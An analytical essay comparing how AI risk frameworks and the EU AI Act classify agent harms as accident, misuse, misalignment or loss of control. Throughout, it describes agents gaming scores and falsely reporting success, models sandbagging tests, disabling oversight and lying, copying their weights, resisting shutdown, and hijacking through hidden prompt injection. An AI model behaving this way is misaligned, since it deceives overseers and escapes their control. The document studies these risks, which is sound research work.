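# How AI governance frameworks classify agent risk: malfunction, misuse and misalignment

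## The difference between an accident, misuse and misalignment

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. It is built on a generative model, the kind that chatbots use to produce text or code on request. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a browser, an email account, a command line or a database. Someone sets a goal, and the agent chooses a step, carries it out, reads the result and chooses the next step. Agents can do harm because they make mistakes, because someone attacks or abuses them, or because they pursue aims that nobody intended. Governments, standards bodies and security organisations have all tried to categorise these harms, but their categories don't match.

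Tools matter here because they remove the person who used to stand between a wrong answer and its effects. If a chatbot suggests a bad database command, a human still has to paste it in and may well notice the error first, but an agent runs the command itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that systems that only make recommendations have limited potential to do harm, while systems with direct control can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Missing context makes the problem worse, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks.) Doctors share a good deal of information by word of mouth that never reaches the digital record, and an agent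 that sees only the record decides without it. An agent that splits a task into smaller and smaller pieces may also lose sight of the original constraints by the time it works on the smallest ones.

The comparison draws on four sets of texts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research, with guidance from over 100 experts. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. NIST, the US agency for standards and measurement, publishes frameworks for managing AI risk. The agentic security guidance comes from security organisations such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses.

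| Text | Author | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | Independent experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio | February 2026 | None; it makes no policy recommendations |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 2024 | Binding law in the EU |
| NIST's AI risk documents | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | From January 2023 | None; voluntary |
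| Agentic security guidance | Security organisations such as OWASP | From 2025 | None; voluntary |

### One deletion, four causes

Suppose a company lets an agent manage its customer database, and one morning the database is gone. The log shows a single delete command, which the agent issued with valid credentials.

Perhaps an employee asked the agent to delete the old test records, and it mistook the live database for the test copy. The agent then openly reported what it had done. This is an accident, meaning harm that no person intended and that the system did not pursue or conceal.

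Or perhaps the agent read a customer email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to delete everything. Then the cause is a compromise, which means an outsider has taken over or redirected the agent.

The agent may also have wiped the database because an employee with a grudge told it to. That is misuse, meaning harm that a person causes on purpose with a working system.

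In the last story, the company scores its agent by the number of unresolved errors in the data. The agent deletes the records, which improves its score because an empty database has no errors, and then writes in its daily summary that it repaired them. This is misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. This form of misalignment is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying a goal or score as written while defeating its purpose.

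In each case, the company has lost the same data and the log contains the same command. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to find out what the agent had read, who had written to it, how the company scored it and what it reported afterwards.

Some of these categories are harder to separate than others. Compromise and misuse both involve a human culprit, and some writers group them together. Shah and colleagues quote a 2018 definition of malicious use that covers both deploying AI against a victim and compromising an AI system to hurt one. Their own definition of misuse is narrower, since it requires that the *user* intends harm, so the planted email fits it badly.

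### Where the categories come from

In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put most of these failures in one category, accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. It counted reward hacking among them. In its running example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision, cover the mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people so that they can't report new messes. The paper classed all of these as accidents because the designer had specified the wrong objective. It sorted accidents by where the error entered the design process, regardless of what the robot was aware of. The designer could have chosen a wrong objective, an objective that was impractical to check often, or a correct objective but with poor training data or an inadequate model.

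By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into just accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They argued for a third, structural perspective on how a technology shapes the incentives around it and how those incentives shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

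Their other case is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off, so a better vision system would not have fixed the problem. The engineers had done this because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

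Shah and colleagues kept misuse and structural risk as categories but split accidents into *mistakes*, where the system causes harm without knowing that the developer did not intend it, and *misalignment*, where it causes harm knowing that the developer did not intend it. They treat specification gaming, which Amodei and colleagues had classed as an accident, as one of two sources of misalignment. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training data and then acts on it in new situations.

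"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because they need different remedies, but it warns that these four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

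The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a similar framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, with four risk types: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, have no separate heading for misalignment and place loss of control under malfunctions.

### Did the system know?

Dividing accidents by what the system knew requires someone to establish what it knew. Shah and colleagues anticipated this problem and defined knowledge very broadly. Under their precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers can train a probe,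 a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it.

A system makes a mistake for an extrinsic reason when the cause lies in its surroundings. For example, it might tell a joke about death that would normally be funny, without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

This makes misalignment a much broader category than the word "knowingly" suggests. Shah and colleagues' examples include a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user already thinks and a loan system biased against minority applicants, though few people would describe the loan system as acting knowingly.

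The broad definition also makes the first version of the database story harder to classify. If nothing available to the agent marked the database as live, the reason was extrinsic and the deletion was a mistake. But if the agent guessed because training had rewarded it for pressing on instead of asking, the cause was in the training and the designers would not endorse it, so the same innocent misreading counts as misalignment. The boundary between mistake and misalignment seems to differ between the everyday and technical senses of "know".

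Specification gaming is hard to classify because it sits on the border between accident and misalignment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as any high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend, regardless of what the model knows. The paper describes eight settings in which models could game a score, and every frontier model tested did so at least some of the time in most of them. In one setting, the model must summarise an article, but the file is empty, and the prompt makes clear that the scoring code checks little more than the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, opened the scoring script and made up a summary, which is hard to read as a misunderstanding.

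Most of the evidence from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is less clear. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers by working through problems step by step. After this training, the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%, and the models wrote about the loopholes more often. The researchers say they can't easily tell whether these models reason about loopholes more or only put into words what the earlier models did silently.

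Another of their experiments varied how much the models reasoned, since more time to think should reduce gaming if it is a reflex and increase it if it is deliberate. High reasoning effort produced more gaming than low effort in all six models, which favours the deliberate explanation, but the error bars overlapped in three of them and the direction of the effect varied between settings. The two Claude models also gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all, so gaming does not seem to require planning, at least for them.

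Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted cheats in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and automatically recorded whether a model used them. The average cheating rate across twelve models was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment with five models, an explicit ban on hacking lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero. Cheating despite the ban is decent evidence of knowledge in a thin sense, since the ban states the developer's intent explicitly. However, the software flags any reading of the hidden file, so it counts a model that was only looking through the folders the same as one that was searching for the answer.

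The most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in cybersecurity tests, reports that METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks, with models showing awareness that this was not what users wanted. If a model writes that it is cheating, that shows it was aware of it in that run, but if it cheats and writes nothing, we can't tell whether it knew. The difference in rates between the two sets of tasks suggests that the setting matters a great deal, whether or not the model is aware of cheating. The paper also covers a benchmark in which hardening the environment cut exploits by 87.7%.

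So knowledge is a workable criterion for a laboratory that can read a model's reasoning and probe its internals, but it works poorly for an insurer, a court or a regulator that has only a log file. Concealment is easier to check from outside. In the fourth database story, the record contains both the false summary and the command that contradicts it. But a false summary doesn't prove concealment, because agents also write false reports by mistake.

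### Cause, intent and outcome

"Accident" and "misuse" each combine several questions, which causes part of the confusion. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks taken from other people's frameworks, separates these questions by coding each risk on three causal factors (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system caused the risk. *Intent* is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each factor also has an "other" value for mixed or unclear cases. A second taxonomy classifies the harm itself into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

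The four deletions show why the separation is useful. The misreading is classified as AI and unintentional. The gamed score is AI and intentional because the deletion was the expected result of pursuing the score, and classifying it this way doesn't require deciding whether the agent "knew" anything about its developer. The grudge and the planted email are both human and intentional, so the causal factors alone don't distinguish a disloyal employee from an outside attacker. The second taxonomy helps distinguish them. In *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public guide, attacks on AI systems are a subdomain and malicious actors are a separate domain. The guide also separates an AI that pursues its own goals, including through reward hacking, from one that merely lacks capability or robustness.

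In the latest version of the paper, from March 2026, Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could code 1,480 of them by cause. The frameworks attribute 42% of these to AI systems and 38% to human decisions (37% elsewhere in the paper), while 21% fall in the "other" group. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. About 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, and the remaining 25% span both phases or have no clear timing.

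Those figures count entries in documents, so a risk that twenty authors copied from each other counts twenty times. They show which risks framework writers have focused on, but they don't measure danger, because Slattery and colleagues did not assess likelihood or severity. Nor have they tested whether outsiders would code the same risks in the same way. A cross-table that Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* reproduces, apparently from an earlier version, is more informative than the totals. Harm that humans cause intentionally after deployment makes up 18% of all entries, and harm that AI causes unintentionally after deployment makes up 15%. Harm that AI causes intentionally after deployment, the category that includes the agent that gamed its score, makes up 5%.

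### Fault, safeguards and tests

The category matters first because it suggests who is responsible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that thinking in terms of misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives and access, while thinking in terms of accidents directs it to an engineer's patience, competence or caution. Responsibility is easy to assign in the case of the employee with the grudge. With the planted email, there is an attacker, but also whoever let the agent treat customers' messages as orders. With the misreading, the obvious question is who gave the agent permission to delete live data. Responsibility is harder to assign with the gamed score, because nobody wanted the deletion, but one person chose the score and another trained the model.

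Some people dislike the word "accident" because it can imply that nobody is to blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the LessWrong forum, one commenter interprets the post to mean that a catastrophe could well come from negligence, which is neither intended nor innocent and so fits neither word. Rohin Shah replied that, for a product, "accident" sounds to him more like blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He seems right about products, though he conceded that in other settings the word does suggest that nobody is at fault.

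The choice of safeguard also depends on the category. Shah and colleagues recommend guarding against mistakes by making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking each action with a separate system before it takes effect, and deploying in stages. They want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors through refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft. They want to address misalignment with better oversight during training and, in case that fails, controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

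Some of these remedies can make another problem worse. More capability prevents many mistakes, but the same paper lists it among the three ingredients of *deceptive alignment*, in which a system pursues a goal that it knows its developers don't want and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although this is avoidable in principle. In the database example, an agent that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is less likely to game its score but more useful to the employee with the grudge.

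The most basic precautions don't depend on the category. In all four stories, the company would have kept its data if the agent had lacked permission to delete the live database, or if there had been a backup the agent couldn't reach. The category matters more for deciding what has to change afterwards.

The distinction perhaps matters most for what a test can prove. Suppose the company rehearses the clean-up task 1,000 times on copies of the database and the agent never deletes the wrong thing. An agent that is at worst faulty does not try to pass the test, so if the rehearsals resemble real work, ordinary statistics apply and the true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. (A system with a failure rate of *p* passes every run with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 0.003.)

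With misuse and compromise, the calculation fails because an attacker looks for the one case that the rehearsals left out. Shah and colleagues propose giving the testers who play the attacker extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. With misalignment, the calculation can fail because of the system itself. A system that behaves well when it detects a rehearsal could pass all 1,000 runs and still delete the database on the first working day. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues were unsure how likely fully deceptive systems were, and they had not yet seen a model acquire long-term goals of its own through misgeneralisation. But a model can spoil a test without having long-term goals. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities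 could go undetected before release.

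## The International AI Safety Report: loss of control as a kind of malfunction

The International AI Safety Report divides the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts both ordinary faults and misalignment under malfunctions, although a misaligned system may be able to spoil a test that would catch an ordinary fault.

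Malicious use covers criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The 2026 edition discusses two, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to form and act on their own judgements. The malfunctions category covers both reliability challenges, such as invented legal citations, and loss of control, which includes scenarios that some experts think could end in human extinction.

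The grouping makes sense if the classes sort harm roughly by what went wrong. In malicious use a person means harm, and in a malfunction the system does something it shouldn't. Systemic risks can arise without either, since harm can come from millions of people using systems that work. On that logic, an AI system that escapes human control without anyone wanting it to is a very large malfunction.

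### Five kinds of unreliability

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the degree to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. They sort the documented problems into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (fabricated information) | Citing a legal precedent that doesn't exist | Any AI system |
| Basic reasoning failure | Getting a calculation wrong | Any AI system |
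| Out-of-distribution failure (unfamiliar input) | Misclassifying an image because the lighting changed | Any AI system |
| Tool use failure | Sending a user's private image to an outside tool | Agents |
| Multi-agent failure | Mismanaging a shared resource because individual incentives conflict with the common good | Groups of agents |

Leading models now pass medical exams, but a good exam score is weak evidence of reliability. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Hallucinations had become rarer by the 2026 edition, but systems still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks, and no combination of methods made them reliable enough for critical uses.

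Agents are riskier because they act directly, which leaves people fewer chances to step in. Groups of agents add further problems. When a lead agent splits a literature review among subagents, for example, one agent's error can pass to the others and grow as it spreads. If the agents all run on the same base model, they may also fail in the same way, so a second agent is a weaker check on the first than it looks. Bengio and colleagues had little evidence of such failures in deployed systems, but wrote that the risks may grow as multi-agent systems become more common.

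Nearly everything in the table is a failure of competence, where the system lacked some knowledge, skill or memory. The shared resource is a partial exception, because the agents follow incentives that conflict with the group's interests. The table doesn't include an agent that deletes records to improve its score, even though no developer or user intended the deletion and the definition of reliability plainly covers it.

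### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores its operator for an hour, until an engineer revokes its password, wouldn't qualify. Experts disagree widely about whether such scenarios will ever occur. Some consider them implausible because they expect that systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first, while others take the scenarios seriously enough to want preparation now.

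Loss of control would require that a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, that it has a propensity to use them that way, and that people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

The relevant capabilities include a system's ability to plan and act autonomously, deceive and persuade people, recognise a test, evade oversight, and make or maintain copies of itself. Bengio and colleagues define all of these by the system's outputs and their effects. Deception, for instance, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Investigators therefore need not establish what the system knew, the question that makes the border between mistake and misalignment so hard to apply in the scheme of Shah and colleagues. They could look for a pattern of false summaries in a month of logs without examining the model's internals. However, a faulty agent whose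 summaries are always wrong in the same direction might also count as deceptive.

The evidence for these capabilities came mostly from laboratories. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. In another, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction encourages this behaviour, the experiment is better evidence that models can behave this way than that they tend to. The same study also describes a model that copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server. Outside such set-ups, models still failed at basic steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks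 needed to rent cloud computers.

Misalignment can create this propensity, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. The first is goal misspecification, in which a developer or user sets a goal that imperfectly represents what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing them that answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The second is goal misgeneralisation. In their example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

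The third condition depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what its operators permit it to do. The coin agent was harmless because it operated in a game. An agent that manages cloud infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. This is the only one of the three conditions that a company buying an agent can change directly, though competition may push the company to grant more access than it should.

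A footnote further limits the discussion to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. This excludes *passive* loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that their control fades. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios partly under human autonomy, which is a systemic risk. They report that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI support. This loss of skill did not require any system to malfunction. The phrase "loss of control" therefore covers risks in two classes, malfunctions and systemic risks.

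### Where a mildly misaligned agent belongs

Bengio and colleagues distinguish their severe loss-of-control scenarios from current cases of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways, which they leave to their discussion of reliability. But a few pages later, still discussing loss of control, they describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". They call this chatbot misaligned in the sense that it produced outputs nobody intended.

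By that test, almost every reliability failure is misalignment. For example, nobody intended a chatbot to cite a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when the airline had no such policy, yet the report lists this as an example of hallucination.

Unreliability and misalignment overlap because of how they are defined. Reliability depends on what the developer or user intends, while misalignment requires a tendency to conflict with the intentions of the developer, the user or society. An agent that persistently works against both its developer and its user is therefore both unreliable and misaligned. The concepts differ only in marginal cases. A one-off error that reflects no tendency is a reliability failure but not misalignment. A fraud agent that does exactly what its developer and user want is reliable, though it conflicts with the intentions of society.

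The agent in the database example, which wiped the records to improve its score and then reported a repair, falls in the overlap between reliability and loss of control. Goal misspecification explains its behaviour, and the report lists that cause under loss of control. But the company can shut the agent down in a minute, so the case does not meet the severity threshold and belongs under reliability, where no row of the table describes it. On the most natural reading, it is a reliability failure whose cause is listed under loss of control.

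The label can affect which safeguards a company uses. For reliability, Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent's use of external tools, which would reveal the delete command behind the false summary. But all the methods they list for finding out whether a system has acquired a bad goal appear under loss of control. A company that classifies the problem as one of reliability could correct the summary without changing the scoring rule.

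A more basic problem is that the headings differ by severity, which depends on where the agent is deployed. Suppose a model that tends to game its scores answers customers' questions at one firm and runs the servers at another. The training flaw is the same in both, but only the second deployment comes anywhere near the conditions for loss of control, and nobody may learn how near until something goes wrong.

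### People inside the malfunction class

Both malfunction headings also include harm that people intend. Under reliability, Bengio and colleagues devote a box to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read. They note that their section concerns unintended failures but that attackers can cause failures deliberately. They also discuss AI systems as targets under cyberattacks, which they class as malicious use, so a planted email that hijacks an agent fits under both malfunction and malicious use.

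A hijacked agent no longer functions as its owner intended, which is enough to make it unreliable under the report's definition. The remedies for hijacking and unreliability also overlap. The report lists adversarial training, which exposes a model to difficult inputs so that it learns to handle them, among the measures for reliability, and it counts NIST's tests of agent hijacking among the efforts to evaluate reliability better.

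The International AI Safety Report also includes under loss of control cases where someone deliberately designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control. That person might be malicious or might believe that AI systems ought to be freer. Some people might also become attached to a system and want to remove its restrictions for ethical reasons. These cases are an odd fit for the malfunction category, because a system that follows such an instruction is working, at least for the person who gave it, and counts as a malfunction only because everyone else has lost control of it.

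This means the absence of human intent can't define the malfunction class. Most of what the class contains does lack human intent, and perhaps that is enough for a survey of research. But anyone counting incidents would have a problem, because two careful people could record the same planted email differently, one as a malfunction and the other as malicious use.

### What moved between the editions

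The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also classified loss of control as a malfunction. It discussed reliability issues under the same heading, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the perspective of system safety, gives the full list of malfunctions as reliability issues, bias and loss of control. The interim report of May 2024 seems to have used the heading "product functionality issues" for what later became reliability.

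The 2025 text still concerned products that fail to fulfil their intended function, and it included harm that arises because users apply a system to an unsuitable task. By 2026 the definition referred to what the developer or user intends. A buyer can compare a product's function with its description, but intentions also figure in the definition of misalignment, so the new wording makes malfunction and misalignment harder to distinguish.

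The International AI Safety Report 2026 dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement other assessments that cover the broader concerns. Nothing suggests that they thought bias had become less serious.

Still, removing bias took away the malfunction class's most useful middle case. A biased loan system has a persistent tendency that nobody intended, and it causes harm today, but it has no prospect of escaping human control. Shah and colleagues classify such a system as misaligned. The malfunction class now ranges from errors of competence to the permanent loss of human control, with no separate heading for milder forms of misalignment.

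### One class or two

The best argument for treating loss of control as a kind of malfunction is that ordinarily no person wanted the harm. That is true both of a system that invents citations and of one that resists shutdown, and in each case the first questions go to whoever built and deployed it. A single class also lets a regulator file a report without first deciding what knowledge to attribute to the system.

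The International AI Safety Report also gives grounds for arguing that unreliability and misalignment have the same cause. According to its section on reliability, even developers often can't explain a model's behaviour or anticipate how it will fail. The account of misalignment, in the section on loss of control, starts from the fact that developers can't fully predict or control what behaviours training will produce. If nobody can predict what a model will do, perhaps nobody understands it well enough to draw a sharp line between its faults and its unwanted goals.

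The safeguards against hallucinations and misalignment differ, however. To reduce hallucinations, developers let a model look facts up in a database or train it further on factual accuracy. They also pilot it in a closed environment to see how it fails. Looking up facts does not help when an agent gives a false report because false reports score well. To manage misalignment, researchers examine a model's internal components, read its written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, and use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. They also try to build *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is unlikely to subvert the measures that control it.

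More importantly, the same treatment can reduce one kind of malfunction and worsen another. Penalising a model for wrong sums should make it better at sums, but Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models for evading oversight can produce outputs that evade monitoring instead of fulfilling the intended goal. Systems have also generally become more reliable as they have improved, while early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive. Anyone who tracked malfunctions as a single trend could see hallucinations fall and miss a rise in this kind of exploitation.

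This seems to me the decisive consideration for safeguards, but it is an argument about causes, and following it would move the boundary that Bengio and colleagues drew.

 

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which draws its research proposals partly from the work of Bengio and colleagues, separates loss of control from reliability to some degree. The edition that the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026 puts the assessment of loss-of-control risk under its own heading, outside the chapter on developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems. This only modestly supports treating the two as separate classes, because the chapters follow stages of work, with assessment first and development second.

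*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* raises a different objection, that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. In the 2018 Uber crash, for instance, the emergency brake stayed off because the engineers had set it that way. A company could fix every failure in the reliability table and still deploy an agent with permissions it clearly shouldn't have.

### How long agents can work alone

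In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. This evidence dates from before December 2025 and is now more out of date than the definitions.

Even at publication, the figures depended on how much failure was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could *reliably* complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The Office of the Chair's announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), referred to some software tasks of multiple hours. Both can be true, since a model may finish a few long tasks but be dependable only on short ones.

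METR measures this with a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

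Bengio and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months since 2019 for the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but METR's January table implied a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. On the seven-month trend, systems might handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, according to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary of the 2026 edition. At a 50% success rate, models had already reached several hours before that edition came out.

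METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the May figure shows that the best model had reached the limit of the test but gives little indication of how far beyond it the model might go. A time horizon also measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended, and an agent may do the same work in much less time.

A 50% success rate on each task makes a long plan unlikely to succeed. If a plan needed five such tasks in a row and their outcomes were independent, it would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The rate could be higher because agents can notice and repair some errors, but opponents would also be trying to stop them.

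The later measurements therefore weaken the claim that agents fail on longer tasks, at least for software work that takes a person several hours. They don't show that a system can combine long plans with deception, replication and resistance to countermeasures, which Bengio and colleagues also considered necessary. Soon after publication, at a session on 20 February 2026, Bengio named agents that run for long periods with access to credentials and the internet as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

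### A lower threshold from the United Nations

The *International AI Safety Report* uses short Key Updates to make corrections between editions, because the field moves too quickly for one annual volume. Updates came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025, as AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) records. No further update seems to have followed the 2026 edition by early October 2026.

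The nearest thing to a successor comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. In the preliminary report, quoted by Rudaw, the panel warned that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and found that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down.

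In September the panel returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that Bengio said a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all occurred together that summer in a real system. The February edition had listed the same three conditions but treated their combination as hypothetical.

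The panel also used a lower threshold, defining loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A break-in that people eventually stopped would hardly qualify under the February definition, since regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly. It might qualify under the panel's definition, because people can stop a system once without being able to do so reliably. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a similarly low threshold.

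The new definition sets a lower threshold, so it covers the mildly misaligned agent more clearly. If operators can't rely on the agent to follow instructions, they have a control problem even when they can still shut it down. But the definition also covers some ordinary faults. For example, an agent might get stuck in a loop and repeat the same payment while a software bug disables the stop button. People can't reliably stop this agent, even though it has no unwanted goal.

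## The EU AI Act: product safety for systems, systemic risk for models

Under the EU AI Act, the looping payment agent must have a working stop button or a similar control only if its provider sells it for a high-risk use. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the requirement covers an agent that decides who gets a loan but not one that pays suppliers' invoices. The rule is the same whether the loop comes from a software bug or an unwanted goal.

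The Act regulates AI *systems* mainly according to their use, and general-purpose AI *models* according to their capabilities. The rules for systems follow European product safety law, which also governs toys and medical devices. Lawmakers added the rules for models late in the negotiations. Most agents come under both sets of rules, because they are systems that contain a general-purpose model.

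Neither set has a category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this a deliberate choice, since a technology-neutral definition doesn't need rewriting whenever designs change. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent meets every part of that definition. The European Commission also says, in the FAQ of its AI Act service desk, that the existing definitions cover agents and that the rules for systems and models therefore apply to them, but it calls its own thinking on agents "only preliminary".

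### Sorting systems by intended purpose

Under the EU AI Act, the *provider* is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. Article 3 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

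A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because it serves one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Agents with the same design can therefore be subject to very different requirements. As Nannini and colleagues point out, an agent that screens CVs must meet the full set of high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Commission estimated when it proposed the Act that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements to meet.

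Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This is much broader than the usual meaning of misuse because it doesn't require any intent to harm. If a company buys an agent to schedule job interviews, the term probably covers a busy manager letting it choose whom to interview, as well as a manager deliberately telling it to exclude everyone over 50.

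The intended purpose is harder to determine when a company sells a general office agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. So an office agent whose manual explains how to sort job applications would still be high-risk, even if its terms of service forbade that use.

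If an employer starts using a low-risk agent for hiring, the employer legally becomes the provider. The original provider must then share its documentation, explain the system's known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use.

Even so, classification will probably remain difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%, though the study dates from March 2023, before the Act's text was final.

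### What a high-risk system must do

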